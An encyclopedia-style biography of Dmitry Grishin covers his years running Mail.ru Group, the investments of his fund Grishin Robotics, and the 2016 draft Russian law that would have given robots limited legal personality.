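# Dmitry Grishin: from Mail.ru Group to Grishin Robotics and the 2016 Russian draft law on robots

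## How did Grishin come to lead Mail.ru Group, and what did he do there?

Dmitry Grishin (born 1978) is a Russian engineer and businessman who for many years ran Mail.ru Group, one of the largest internet companies in the Russian-speaking world. He trained in a robotics faculty but made his career in the internet industry. Grishin Robotics, the venture capital firm he founded in 2012, paid for Russia's first draft law on robots in December 2016.

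### From a student hostel to chief executive

Grishin studied at Bauman Moscow State Technical University, where he graduated with distinction from the Faculty of Robotics and Complex Automation, according to *Dmitry Grishin*, a short biography on the robotics website Robohub. His degree was in computer-aided design, the use of software to draw and model products, according to Mail.Ru Group's *Annual report 2010*. His first jobs were also in software.

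In December 1998, aged 20 and still a student, Grishin began programming for Axiom, a company in Florida, from his hostel in Moscow. MIT Technology Review's 2013 profile, *Dmitry Grishin, 34*, says he was overseeing Axiom's programmers in Florida by the age of 20. That is possible, but it would have been a quick promotion, since he started as a software engineer and became a senior one only in October 1999, the month he turned 21.

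In March 2000 Grishin took a job at netBridge, a company that the investor Yuri Milner managed, and he kept working for Axiom as a consultant until May 2001. The Russian-language internet, or Runet, was small then, and its entrepreneurs mostly copied American ideas. Grishin headed project development at Molotok.ru, netBridge's auction site, which was a copy of eBay.

The better account of Grishin's start at Molotok.ru is MIT Technology Review's, which has him joining the site in 2000. Dillow (2013), in *Dmitry Grishin on the robots of the future*, wrote in Fortune that he founded it as a young programmer in the late 1990s, but he was working for Axiom then. Mail.ru Group's biography says he co-founded the group but makes no such claim about Molotok.ru. Wikiwand's *Dmitry Grishin*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry and weak evidence by itself, agrees with MIT Technology Review and gives him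 a dated post as an employee. As head of project development at a young website, he may have done much of what a founder does, which is perhaps why Fortune called him one.

The e-mail service Mail.ru belonged to a different company, Port.ru, which Eugene Goland, Michael Zaitsev and Alexey Krivenkov had founded in 1998. By 2000 the service led the Russian market. After the dot-com bubble burst in the United States, investment dried up for both Port.ru and netBridge. Milner arranged their merger in February 2001. The combined company became Mail.ru, and in October it opened a portal, a home page that gathers mail, news and other services in one place.

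Grishin came to Mail.ru through this merger, from netBridge, where he had started in 2000. His biography in the 2010 annual report has him joining "Mail.Ru" that year, although the chronology in the same report dates the company of that name to 2001. Read literally, the biography would put him at Port.ru, but the company seems to have counted service with either predecessor as service with itself. Robohub gives 2001, the year of the merger.

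Milner ran the merged company at first. Grishin became technical director in December 2001 and executive director in June 2002, then succeeded Milner as chief executive in April 2003, at the age of 24.

By then he had learned to run internet services on very little money. After the dot-com crash cut off Molotok.ru's funding, he searched online for equipment that failed American dot-coms were selling off and, as MIT Technology Review reported, bought $100,000 networking devices for $5,000. Later, as the e-mail service grew, he bought inexpensive servers from China and used software to create redundancy, so that more than one machine could do the same job or hold the same data. Users therefore kept their mail when a server broke, and the company could rely on cheaper machines.

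These stories appear to come from Grishin himself, and the 95 percent discount was probably a memorable bargain rather than the usual price. He acknowledged that thrift was not enough. "2001 to 2003 was really, really difficult," he told Dillow, and growth came only after companies regained confidence in the internet and began buying advertising again.

### What "co-founder" means

News reports and company documents call Grishin a co-founder of Mail.ru Group. The title is accurate, but he did not start the e-mail service, which was two years old when he joined netBridge.

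Mail.ru Group was founded in May 2005 as Digital Sky Technologies (DST), a holding company that bought stakes in internet businesses. Grishin was then running Mail.ru, one of the businesses DST came to own. According to Mail.ru Group's 2010 report, DST took control of Mail.ru only in December 2008. It reached full ownership in August and September 2010, when the South African media company Naspers, Mail.ru's managers and other minority holders exchanged their Mail.ru shares for shares in DST. DST then renamed itself Mail.ru Group, after its best-known business.

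The company itself did not always distinguish the two dates. In the 2010 report, it traced its origins to 1998 and its formation as a group to 2005. But Mail.Ru Group's *Appointment of new Chairman* (2012) gave 1998 as the year the company was founded and called Grishin its co-founder on the same page. A reader would conclude from those two statements that he launched the e-mail service at 19 or 20.

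In that announcement, Milner described Grishin as someone "whom I brought in as a co-founder". The wording suggests that an investor gave a trusted manager a place in a new holding company. Milner was also a co-founder, and the investor Gregory Finger was a founding member. It is unclear what Grishin contributed to DST in 2005 beyond his work at Mail.ru.

### The business he ran

As chief executive of Mail.ru, Grishin added other services to its email. The company launched an instant messenger, Mail.Ru Agent, in May 2003, a games portal in 2006 and a social network, My World, in 2007. In November 2010 he became chief executive of the whole group, which by then also owned the social network Odnoklassniki ("classmates"), the messenger ICQ and the recruitment site HeadHunter. It held about a third of VKontakte, the largest Russian social network, and small stakes in Facebook, Zynga and Groupon.

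Mail.ru Group reported 2010 revenue of $324.7 million, up 64 percent from the year before, by a measure that combines its main businesses. Under international accounting rules, revenue was $275.3 million. Advertising brought in 39 percent of the combined total. More than half came from users, who paid small sums for extras in online games, for virtual gifts and for special features on the social networks.

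The social network Odnoklassniki had charged people to join, and the fee earned $3.5 million in the first half of 2010. The group dropped the fee as soon as it took control in August because, as Grishin wrote in the annual report, "joining a social network should be free". New registrations rose almost fourfold on the first day without the fee. The average number of people who paid for something on the site each month also rose, from 1.0 million in the first half of the year to 1.2 million in the second.

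The group listed its shares in London in November 2010, in what MIT Technology Review called the first large stock-market listing by a Russian internet firm. The magazine's figure for the money raised, $912 million, is the usual one. The figure in Grishin's report to shareholders is $1,003 million, for the company and its selling shareholders together. This is almost exactly a tenth higher, probably because the banks sold a tenth more shares after the initial sale, as they often have the right to do.

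Grishin said that recruiting engineers was one of the main reasons for the listing, since a listed company can pay its staff partly in share options. More than 200 employees received options that December. In 2011 the group started a programming contest, the Russian Code Cup, and opened a training centre at Bauman, Grishin's old university.

Grishin did not control the company, although Bloomberg later wrote of his "empire", and he did not sit on the board at first. The company had two classes of share, one with 25 votes per share and the other with one. After the listing, founders, directors and employees together held 17.7 percent of the votes. Investors who had bought in London owned 19.9 percent of the capital but had only 0.6 percent of the votes. Two large shareholders, a Naspers subsidiary and an investment vehicle called NMT, together held 80 percent of the votes.

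Grishin became chairman on March 14, 2012, when Milner left, and remained chief executive. The practical change was smaller than the titles suggest. Ksenia Chabanenko, a company spokeswoman, told Solovyova (2012, *Yury Milner Leaves Mail.ru*) that Milner had not been involved in operations in recent years and had worked more on investments.

Over the following years the group sold the foreign stakes and other assets outside its main business. According to Mail.Ru Group's *Annual Report 2016*, it sold more than $2 billion of these assets and returned about $1.7 billion to shareholders. It also spent heavily in Russia, buying the remaining 48 percent of VKontakte in September 2014. VKontakte's revenue doubled within two years, a year sooner than the company had promised.

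Mail.ru found it harder to grow outside Russia. MIT Technology Review described it as "Russia's Yahoo, not its Google", a popular site with a less than fashionable audience. The Cyrillic alphabet had slowed foreign competitors, but Facebook was gaining Russian users, so Grishin decided "to go on the attack" in other countries. In 2012 the company launched a rival to Twitter that it had built in a month. The service offered large pictures and video before Twitter did, but it failed.

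The more serious attempt was My.com, which Grishin launched in November 2013 to sell the group's products abroad, with operations in California. It began with myMail, a free e-mail app for phones, and later added games. By 2016, two of the group's big online games, Armored Warfare and Skyforge, had fallen short of the company's expectations. The group did better by buying the mobile game maker Pixonic, whose War Robots became the group's second-largest title.

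Terry Schallich, an investment banker at Pacific Crest Securities, told MIT Technology Review that the company's performance marked Grishin as "an innovative visionary". Schallich's firm had helped to manage the listing, so the company's accounts are better evidence. Mail.Ru Group's *Annual report 2011* covers the first full year after the listing, when revenue rose 59 percent to $515.4 million and net profit rose from $80.8 million to $208.6 million. Some of this came from the growth of the Russian internet, which in 2011 became the largest in Europe by number of users. Grishin was good at turning that growth into profit in the Russian-language market, but he had much less success abroad.

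### How he left

Grishin gave up the post of chief executive on October 26, 2016. He announced the change in a quarterly trading update from Mail.Ru Group (2016), saying he was doing so "to focus more on strategy, international expansion and M&A" (mergers and acquisitions). Boris Dobrodeev, until then the head of VKontakte, took over daily operations as CEO (Russia), while Grishin remained chairman and, in his words, "fully involved".

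The quarter had been slow. Excluding Pixonic, revenue grew 5 percent, and income from online games fell 13.5 percent. But advertising was up 21 percent, and the company had no debt and about 9.6 billion roubles in cash. It was not doing badly enough to have to remove its chief executive, and there is no strong reason to doubt his explanation, which did not involve robotics. Still, when Grishin Robotics released its draft law that December, Grishin was chairman of Mail.ru Group and no longer managed it day to day.

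He was chairman for another five and a half years, while control of the company changed hands. By early 2017, the holding company USM had sold its stake, which carried 63.5 percent of the votes, to the mobile operator MegaFon. In October 2018, a new corporate vehicle, MF Technologies, replaced four directors (Mail.Ru Group, *Changes in the Board of Directors*, 2018), but Grishin was not one of them.

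Before the 2018 presidential election, while Grishin was chairman, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki promoted "Putin Team", a group of public figures who backed Vladimir Putin's re-election. *How the Kremlin Turned Tech Whiz-Kid VK Into a Loss-Making State Corporation* (Kolomychenko, 2026) counts this among the dealings with the Kremlin that hurt the company's reputation. It does not tie the decision to Grishin, and Dobrodeev was running daily operations by then.

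The company renamed itself VK in October 2021. At the end of that year, Kolomychenko writes, the billionaire Alisher Usmanov sold it to companies controlled by Yury Kovalchuk, a friend of Putin. Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father is a senior Kremlin official, became chief executive soon afterwards. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Three directors from Naspers resigned on March 4 and two independent directors on March 7, according to Interfax's *VK cofounder Dmitry Grishin steps down as chairman*.

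Grishin resigned as chairman and director on May 11, 2022. VK's *Change to the Board of Directors* (2022) announced his resignation the next day, with thanks from Kiriyenko, but gave no reason. The war and the new owners are the obvious possible reasons, but his motive can only be inferred. The make-up of the board suggests that the new owners may have been a factor. The four remaining directors all held posts at MF Technologies, at its shareholders Sogaz and Gazprom Media, or at the gas company Gazprom, and Grishin was the last director without such a post to leave.

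Interfax's *Gazprom spokesman Sergei Kupriyanov appointed VK board chairman* (2022) reports that the company appointed Kupriyanov, a board member since December 2021, to succeed him on May 24. MF Technologies then held 4.8 percent of VK's capital but controlled the company with 57.3 percent of the votes. The company already had unequal voting rights when Grishin listed it in London.

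## Why did Grishin start a robotics fund, and what did it invest in?

In June 2012, while still running Mail.ru Group, Grishin returned to robotics as an investor rather than an engineer. He founded Grishin Robotics to invest in companies that made robots for ordinary people.

### His reasons

Grishin liked machines long before he worked in software. As a child he had a passion for construction sets, according to RUSSOFT's *From Russia, With Robotics* (2013). He told MIT Technology Review that when he saw his first Western video recorder, at about 12, he was fascinated by the mechanism that drew in the tape. He also admired Lunokhod 2, a Soviet rover that people on Earth drove across the moon in 1973. He was impressed "that you can sit on Earth and drive the device." His first investment was also in a robot that people steer remotely.

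Grishin said he waited until 2012 because robot parts had become cheap by then. He told Dillow that a one-dollar sensor could go into a $200 chair and show whether anyone was sitting in it, with almost no effect on the chair's price. He compared robots with e-mail, which hardly anyone in Russia used in 2000 and millions used a decade later. He had built a business on that change and expected robots to spread the same way.

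Grishin knew that cheap parts alone do not give people a reason to buy a robot. He said early home computers had the same problem until games and other programs gave people a use for them. His model was iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. He said the company had found a market for existing technology and had invented no special technology for the Roomba.

Governments and industry were by far the biggest customers for robots at the time. Grishin chose the consumer market because of a theory that he admitted might be wrong: "If people don't see a technology they won't believe in it." He thought robots in the home would get press coverage and inspire children, and that money would follow. He also complained that venture capitalists copied one another and that almost none of them invested in hardware. In *Valery Komissarova on when investing in robots is the right move*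 (Keay, 2014), Komissarova, the firm's business development director, said that a fair number of people had called the firm "absolutely crazy" when it started.

### The first fund

Grishin launched the firm on June 15, 2012, with an office in New York. He planned to announce it that day at f.ounders, a technology conference in the city, according to the Associated Press article *Russian Internet CEO launches robotics fund in US* (2012). The $25 million was his own money. MIT Technology Review reported that he said that year it was about 15 percent of his net worth. That would put his fortune at roughly $167 million.

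Grishin Robotics described itself in its launch announcement, *Mail.Ru Group Co-Founder Creates New Investment Company Focused on Robotics* (2012), as the first firm in the world to invest only in personal robotics. It planned to back companies that wanted to bring "already working products" to the mass market, in areas such as home maintenance, education and healthcare.

In Robohub's *Dmitry Grishin on evaluating robotic investment opportunities* (2013), Grishin explained how he chose companies. He asked first what practical problem a company wanted to solve, then how big the market was and who the founders were. He preferred two founders, one technical and one who understood marketing and sales. They needed a prototype, and some early sales were a good sign. He would give advice but did not want to run the company, because he thought an investor who did so was on "a road to nowhere".

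Grishin was also particular about robots' looks and manufacturing. In a 2014 interview, Xconomy's *Dmitry Grishin Talks Ugly Robots and Mistakes Hardware Startups Make*, he said that "nobody will buy ugly robots" and that start-ups usually underestimated how hard it was to produce a robot in quantity.

Grishin also wanted robots that could sell for less than $2,000, RUSSOFT reported, because consumers were unlikely to buy many at a higher price. He similarly told Dillow that a robot should cost no more than a MacBook. Komissarova told Keay that the potential was much greater for robots that the average person could buy for $100 to $200.

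The firm's first investments were small. It put $500,000 into Swivl, which made a $199 robotic video device for uses such as online teaching, and $300,000 into NanoSatisfi, a maker of small satellites that later became Spire. With $250,000 each for Double Robotics and RobotAppStore, its disclosed investments totaled $1.3 million by July 2013, about a twentieth of the fund.

### Double Robotics

The first of these investments, in Double Robotics in September 2012, best shows what Grishin was looking for. The company, which had just been through the start-up programme Y Combinator, made a telepresence robot, an iPad on a two-wheeled base that stands in for a person who is somewhere else. The remote worker appears on the screen, as in a video call, and steers the base. According to Y Combinator, this lets the worker move around an office without scheduling a call.

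The robot's list price was $2,499, but early buyers could order it for $1,999, according to Grishin Robotics (2012). Only the early price was under the limit Grishin gave the following year. In the month after its launch, Double took 600 orders from 44 countries, worth $1.2 million.

Double had sold out its first production run and needed money to manufacture more. David Cann, a co-founder, had read about the fund in June, as the company was starting at Y Combinator with a prototype. He called Grishin Robotics Double's largest investor to date and praised the firm's knowledge of the industry's "past mistakes". Grishin was investing in a company that already had a working product and paying customers. He said he liked the product's simple design and a price that a wide audience could afford.

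Double may not have been the "consumer-oriented product" Grishin called it. Its announced customers included 24 universities and 17 Fortune 500 companies, and the uses it listed, such as museum tours and security surveillance, were mostly for institutions. Grishin told Robohub in 2013 that police and military organisations were already buying telepresence robots but that the consumer market was harder to predict.

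Neither side disclosed how much of the company the $250,000 bought. In *Grishin Invests $250,000 in Double Robotics’ Telepresence Platform*, Ackerman pointed out that the size of the stake would have shown what Grishin thought Double was worth. Ackerman also doubted the market, because several companies had tried telepresence "without tremendous success".

Double survived and went on to sell a self-driving version of its robot. The Robot Report describes the version as a robot for people who cannot be at work or school in person, and lists the company as privately held. The robot seems to have found a lasting use, though not the household use that Grishin's theory depended on. The later value of his stake is not public.

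### RobotAppStore and Bolt

Grishin also invested in businesses that might help other robot makers. In December 2012 Grishin Robotics put $250,000 into RobotAppStore, an online shop with hundreds of programs for dozens of robots. One program made a Roomba deliver a birthday cake and sing "Happy Birthday". The investment fitted Grishin's expectation that all robots would connect to the internet and share what they learned, an idea known as cloud robotics.

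Robohub's *Grishin Robotics invests in RobotAppStore* (2012) pointed out a difficulty with an app store for robots. Phones and personal computers had common platforms, but robots had neither a common platform nor a common function. A program for a vacuum cleaner, for example, is no use on a drone. By 2014, Xconomy's list of the fund's investments no longer included RobotAppStore but did include RobotsLAB, a San Francisco company that used robots to teach mathematics and physics.

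Grishin Robotics invested in Bolt, a Boston accelerator that helped hardware start-ups develop their products and gave them a workshop for building prototypes. It joined Logitech, Autodesk and several individuals in a $3.5 million funding round, according to Robohub's *Bolt closes funding round and opens applications* (2013). FinSMEs reported that it also invested in Bolt's second fund, of $25 million. Backing Bolt was probably a sensible way to find companies as well as help them. Petnet, which made a pet feeder that owners controlled by phone, received money from both Bolt and Grishin Robotics.

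### The $100 million fund

In April 2016 the firm announced a second fund, four times the size of the first. Grishin had supplied all the money for the first fund, but Grishin Robotics (2016) said that institutions and individuals from Europe and the United States had invested in the second. It did not name them. Komissarova also declined to name them in East-West Digital News' *Dmitry Grishin raises second fund to “pursue trillion-dollar opportunity”*, but confirmed that Grishin and a new partner, Verdi Israelyan, had contributed. Israelyan had worked at DST and Goldman Sachs and been chief operating officer at Mail.ru Group.

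The new fund could invest up to $10 million in one company and would mostly join later funding rounds than the first fund had. It would also consider companies that sold to other businesses, such as makers of warehouse robots and data software. The firm's 12 earlier investments were all in the United States, and it now planned to invest in Europe too. The firm did not mention Russia, although it released a draft law on robots for that country eight months later.

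The announcement contrasted "single-purpose devices" with the many-purpose humanoid robots that people had mainly imagined until then. Grishin had not previously backed humanoids. In 2013 he told Dillow that he "absolutely" did not believe in them in the near future, because they cost thousands of dollars and solved no particular problem. Of the known investments, RobotAppStore came about the closest, since it sold programs for a humanoid called Nao.

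The firm now defined its field more broadly, to include any device that combined sensors with software, even if few people would call it a robot. Komissarova had already told Keay in 2014 that she counted Nest, known for its smart thermostat, as a consumer robotics company.

Grishin gave his reasons in an interview with IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Mail.ru's Dmitry Grishin Doubles Down on Robotics With New $100 Million Fund* (2016). His first investments had taught him that even one task, such as feeding a pet, was very difficult for a robot. Founders from software were used to fixing mistakes with an update, but customers returned faulty robots.

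In 2013 Grishin suggested that cheap robots might set off a boom in applications, as cheap smartphones had. By 2016 he was drawing a different lesson from the smartphone, stressing how long it had taken to arrive. For about ten years people had bought separate phones, cameras and music players, each with its own market, before one device combined them. He expected robots to follow the same order, with general-purpose machines coming last.

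### Ring, Spin and later investments

The new fund's first investment was in Ring, which makes a doorbell with a video camera. Ring raised $61.2 million in a round led by Richard Branson and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. Two years later, East-West Digital News' *“Next years promise to be no less interesting,” says Grishin* attributed the entire $61.2 million to Grishin Robotics. That must be a mistake, since the same outlet had earlier reported that figure as the round's total, and the fund's limit was $10 million per company. Grishin Robotics' actual share is not public.

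Amazon bought Ring in 2018 for $1 billion. As of 2023, more than 10 million people had one of its doorbells, according to Fortune (2025). When the second fund opened, the first had not yet sold any of its holdings, and IEEE Spectrum had not predicted a billion-dollar sale. The sale made Ring a success for the firm, but outsiders can't calculate the profit because they don't know the size of the firm's stake or the price it paid.

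Grishin Robotics led an $8 million funding round for Spin, a scooter-sharing company, in May 2017. The round reportedly valued Spin at $40 million, according to State Library of Queensland's *In a Spin* (2018). Ford agreed to buy Spin in November 2018 for an undisclosed price, which *Ford enters scooter wars with acquisiton of startup Spin* (2018) puts at $80 million to $100 million, citing news reports. If both figures are right, Spin's value at least doubled in 18 months. Grishin Robotics' gain could have been smaller, because any shares Spin issued in between would have reduced its percentage stake.

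The firm still invested in robotics companies, including Zipline, which delivers goods by drone. kando.tech also lists it among the investors in a $17.2 million round for Starship, whose small wheeled robots make local deliveries. In 2018 it partnered with Epic Games to promote Unreal Engine, software best known for its use in video games, as a tool for training and testing robots in simulation (Epic Games, 2018).

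After that, its known investments moved further from robotics. Animation Magazine (2020) reported that Ziva Dynamics, which made software for simulating film and game characters, raised $7 million in May 2020 from a group that Grishin Robotics helped lead. Studios had used the software for the dragons in *Game of Thrones*. Venture Capital Archive's *Grishin Robotics* lists Unity, a maker of game software, among the buyers of companies the firm had backed, and the company it bought was probably Ziva.

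In 2021 the firm joined a $10.25 million round for Club Feast, a service for ordering restaurant meals in advance. The venture firm General Catalyst led the round. The size and outcome of Grishin Robotics' investment are not public.

### The firm in 2025 and 2026

By December 2024 Grishin Robotics described itself on LinkedIn as an early-stage fund for "broader consumer categories", including games, food and education. It had two to ten employees, and its recent posts were about apps, games and advertising.

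The firm was still commenting on other investors' robot deals on X in October 2025, when LunarCrush copied its posts. In one post, the firm argued that robots built for a single task offered the best near-term returns. Grishin had said the same in 2016.

Private Equity List still named Grishin as founding partner in August 2026, but its profile is weak evidence of what he does now because it also calls him chief executive of Mail.ru Group, a post he left in 2016. The latest investment that village.do lists is from September 2022. There seems to be no public record that the firm raised a new fund or made an investment in 2025 or 2026, or that Grishin started another venture in those years. The firm may have made investments without announcing them.

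### Was he right about personal robots?

When Grishin started the fund, he believed personal robotics was ready for the mainstream. Robohub's *Grishin Robotics with Dmitry Grishin* (2012) cited an ABI Research estimate that the market could exceed $18 billion in 2015. But Grishin did not think the market had taken off by April 2016, when he told IEEE Spectrum, "It's still very early days." He said much the same after Amazon bought Ring.

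His investments suggest that he was too early about robots but largely right about cheap sensors. He had told Dillow that sensors would spread first and that machines that could act on the physical world would come later. Ring fits the first part of that prediction well, because it put a connected camera on millions of front doors but is not a robot in the ordinary sense.

The delivery robots came closer to what Grishin had imagined. Starship had 2,700 robots and had made nine million deliveries by October 2025, according to one of the firm's posts. But Grishin had expected households to own robots, and the people who receive these deliveries do not buy one.

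Robot vacuum cleaners became a mass-market product, but iRobot, the company Grishin most admired, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea Robotics, its Chinese manufacturer and lender. iRobot still had 42 percent of the American market for robot vacuums, according to Liebergall (2025) in *Roomba bites the dust*. Grishin had already told Robohub in 2013 that Samsung, LG and "a lot of Chinese companies" were entering iRobot's market.

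## Why did Grishin commission a law on robots, and what became of it?

In December 2016, about two months after Grishin stepped down as chief executive of Mail.ru Group, the law firm Dentons drafted a law on robots for Grishin Robotics. Vladislav Arkhipov and Victor Naumov, two lawyers in the firm's Russian practice who also taught at St Petersburg State University, wrote the draft. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context* (Arkhipov and Naumov, 2017) later printed the whole text.

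*Ethical and legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence in Russia* (Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) dates the "Grishin law" to 2017 and adds a third author, Andrey Neznamov. This is probably a mix-up with a later document that Neznamov wrote with Naumov. Dentons (2017) confirmed the December 2016 date in a press release.

### Grishin's case for a law

Grishin set out his arguments in the Russian press that December. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina's *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics* summarises them from an article in the online newspaper Meduza. Grishin proposed to treat robots partly like animals and partly like companies. He said that artificial intelligence has no emotions but, "like animals, is capable of independent actions". He compared a robot to a company because both could be a "special legal design", something that has rights only because the law grants them.

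The draft law compared robots to both animals and companies. An animal moves by itself but is still someone's property. The comparison to companies goes much further, because a company can own things, sign contracts and owe money in its own name.

Grishin also said the idea rested on the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov published in 1942. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. East-West Digital News' *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation* (2017), which draws on a report in the business daily Vedomosti, gives a weaker version, in which Grishin said Asimov's laws could be relevant when applying the new law. This version fits the draft better, since the draft contains none of the three laws. Vedomosti also reported that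 the proposal included a register of robots.

These arguments explain what kind of law Grishin wanted, but not why he paid for one. Arkhipov and Naumov wrote that the draft was meant to start an expert discussion before robots became common in daily life. They thought Russia was seriously behind in robotics. They also wrote that it would be too late to regulate if lawmakers waited until harm by robots was a mass problem.

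An investor in robots also gains from clear rules, because makers, buyers and insurers can then work out who will pay when something goes wrong. Grishin may well have had this in mind, though he is not known to have said so. A Russian law would have done little for the companies he had already backed, which were all in the United States.

It is unclear who first suggested the draft law. Dentons had already worked on similar proposals for the Internet of Things, 3D printing and virtual worlds, so the idea could just as easily have come from its lawyers as from Grishin.

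### What the draft provided

The draft would have amended Russia's Civil Code, which governs property, contracts and compensation for harm. It defined a robot as a device that can act, choose its actions and assess their consequences, based on information from its surroundings and without full human control. A program counted only if it was part of a separate device that could act autonomously, so a delivery robot could qualify but a trading program on a server could not.

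The draft would have treated most robots as ordinary property, subject to the general rules on property unless the law provided otherwise, as the Civil Code does with animals. It prohibited anyone who made, maintained or operated a civilian robot from giving it functions knowingly designed to harm people or break Russian law. This was the closest the draft came to Asimov's laws of robotics, though it bound people rather than robots.

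The main novelty was the robot-agent, a robot with a limited legal personality of its own. A robot could become one in two steps:

- The manufacturer registered the model in a state register. This was voluntary, and it covered models rather than individual machines.
- The owner of a particular robot of that model publicly declared that it was starting to work as a robot-agent.

Until both had happened, the law would treat the robot's actions as those of its possessor, the person or company using it, whether they owned or leased it. Afterwards the robot could hold separate property, make contracts in its own name and answer for its debts with that property. It could also act as its owner's representative, but only if the owner had announced this publicly and the robot carried an electronically signed record of its authority.

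People would still have had a good deal of control over robot-agents. The possessor would normally manage the robot by changing its software settings, and a court could apply the rules on a company's highest governing body by analogy. The owner and possessor would not be allowed to alter the registered model, and if either did, the robot would have to stop working until the change was in the register. The government would decide which kinds of business robot-agents could do. Only a robot's owner could represent its interests in court.

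Every robot-agent also needed an emergency function for legal disputes that its software could not resolve. A customer who used the function would freeze the transaction until a human or a company took over. Customers who used it without good reason would have to pay for any losses they caused.

### Who would pay

The draft law limits an owner's liability for a robot-agent's debts to the property entrusted to the robot, much as shareholders' liability is limited when a company fails. Suppose an owner entrusts a robot-agent with 30,000 roubles of property, and the robot runs up a debt of 50,000 roubles by buying goods on credit. The owner is liable for only 30,000 roubles, and the seller loses the other 20,000.

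If the same robot knocked down a passer-by and caused 500,000 roubles of harm, its possessor would owe the full amount, even without being at fault, provided the robot counted as a source of increased danger. The draft put a robot in this category if its design or software made harm more likely because people could not fully control it. For this purpose the draft again treated the robot-agent as property, and its possessor was liable in the same way as the possessor of a car.

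In both cases the owner or possessor could avoid liability by proving that the developer, the manufacturer or a maintenance firm had caused the problem. That company would then be liable whether or not it was at fault. Grishin invested in robot makers, but the bill was probably not meant only to protect them, since it included this rule.

### Two claims in the press

Press reports listed four crimes involving robots, but the published draft contains none. East-West Digital News listed them as building a robot to commit a crime, switching off the safeguards that stop a robot harming people, building a robot that could harm people, and building one that cannot "understand" that someone could use it to cause harm. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina list the last two differently. The fourth crime on their list seems to concern a builder who does not realise that a robot could be used to cause harm, which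 makes more sense than punishing someone for a robot's lack of understanding.

Kremlyov and Vimyatnina present the list as Grishin's own view of when prosecution would be justified, and this is probably the explanation. The draft changed only the Civil Code, and its ban on harmful functions carried no penalty. Arkhipov and Naumov expected changes to the Criminal Code later, after a general law on robotics.

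Their article may have added to the confusion about what the draft contained. It describes the bill as dividing robots into household, medical, transport and other categories and regulating access to their information systems, but the printed text does neither. Those provisions may have belonged to the separate law on robotics that the two lawyers said they were also writing.

The other claim, that the Russian government aimed to enact the draft early the next year, is very unlikely to be true. It comes from a legal trade article, *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*, which also says that the document was meant mainly to start a discussion and had gone to scientific and academic institutions for comment. Arkhipov and Naumov called their text a starting point and wrote that it was not fit for direct use in lawmaking. In February 2017 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the Duma, the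 lower house of parliament, said that laws on relations between robots and humans could be in place by 2022. He is unlikely to have given that date if the government had been about to pass such a law.

### Objections to the draft

Grishin thought the proposal was the first of its kind in the world. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina objected that others, including members of the European Parliament, had been discussing such ideas for years, some in more detail. South Korea began work on an ethics charter for robots in 2007 and adopted a law to promote "smart robots" in 2008. Arkhipov and Naumov claimed only that theirs was the first draft law on robotics in Russia, which seems correct.

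The objection to legal personality is more serious. Vasiliev and colleagues wrote that most researchers thought it premature to grant robots legal personality, and that the law could achieve the same goals by treating them as property. Arkhipov and Naumov had already conceded that the question was probably not yet pressing in practice, but they wrote that legal theory should develop ahead of technology and that parts of the problem might already matter in practice.

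They also answered the objection that a machine cannot be a legal person because it has no mind. Companies have no minds either, and the draft relied on the theory that a legal person is a fiction created by the law. Gadzhiev, who was a judge of Russia's Constitutional Court, and Voinikanis develop this point at length in *Can a Robot Be a Subject of Law?* (2018). They note that Indian courts recognise Hindu idols as legal persons, with a human guardian to act for them, and that some countries once treated ships in the same way. They argue that the question is practical and that lawmakers should settle it by weighing the economic and social drawbacks against the benefits.

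This shows that a robot could be a legal person, but not that anyone needs it to be one. The best case for legal personhood was probably a robot that trades on its own account with a fixed sum at risk. But software with no body does much of the automated trading, and the draft excluded such software.

Vasiliev and colleagues also feared that makers and owners would use a robot's legal personality to escape liability. The draft partly addressed this by making manufacturers liable without fault and setting no limit on what the possessor of a dangerous robot might owe. The objection is stronger for debts, because the draft set no minimum for the property a robot-agent must hold. An owner could therefore have used one to trade with almost no property to cover its debts. Vasiliev and colleagues thought that robots should have legal personality only if they had enough property or liability insurance.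 The government could have required this under the draft's general power to set further conditions, but it would not have had to.

The draft also left a gap in liability for injuries, because it allowed one robot-agent to possess another. If a robot-agent with 30,000 roubles possessed a dangerous robot that hurt someone, the robot-agent would be the one liable, and the victim might recover no more than 30,000 roubles. The gap may have been unintentional, but a careful owner could have used it to avoid the unlimited liability in the earlier example.

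Vasiliev and colleagues were also right that the draft did not clearly distinguish the robot as a person from the robot as property. If a small, slow robot-agent broke a shop window, it would probably not be a source of increased danger, so the rule of unlimited liability would not obviously apply. But the breakage would not be a contract debt either, so a court would have had to decide whether the owner could rely on the limit.

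### What became of it

The draft did not become law. Arkhipov and Naumov wrote in 2017 that they were revising it, and they proposed that the state first adopt a national concept for robotics, then a general law, then changes to other codes and laws, and finally detailed regulations.

The draft law's clearest successor was an international model convention on robotics and artificial intelligence, written in 2017 by Naumov and Neznamov, who headed Robopravo, a Russian research centre on robot regulation. Dentons (2018) said that the convention built on the work for Grishin Robotics. It had 42 rules, as McNabb reported for the website DRONELIFE, and covered topics including a "red button" for robots, higher-risk robots and military robots.

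The convention also focused more on catastrophe than the 2016 draft had. In Realnoe Vremya's interview *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Neznamov said that even a tiny chance of AI destroying humanity meant lawyers had to intervene. The centre sent the convention to the Duma, the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the United Nations, and a Duma committee planned to consider it in the first half of 2018. Neznamov did not expect the UN to adopt it unchanged, and there is no sign that it became binding anywhere.

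In 2020 the Russian state instead began to let companies test new technology under special exemptions from existing law. According to Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise*, the first such law took effect in Moscow on July 1, 2020, and a wider one followed for the rest of the country. The government's 2020 concept for regulating AI and robotics came from the Ministry of Economic Development, according to Made in Russia's *The Russian Federation has created a concept for the regulation*. Arkhipov and Naumov had recommended a concept as the first step, but this is weak evidence that the ministry was following them, because it was an obvious place to start.

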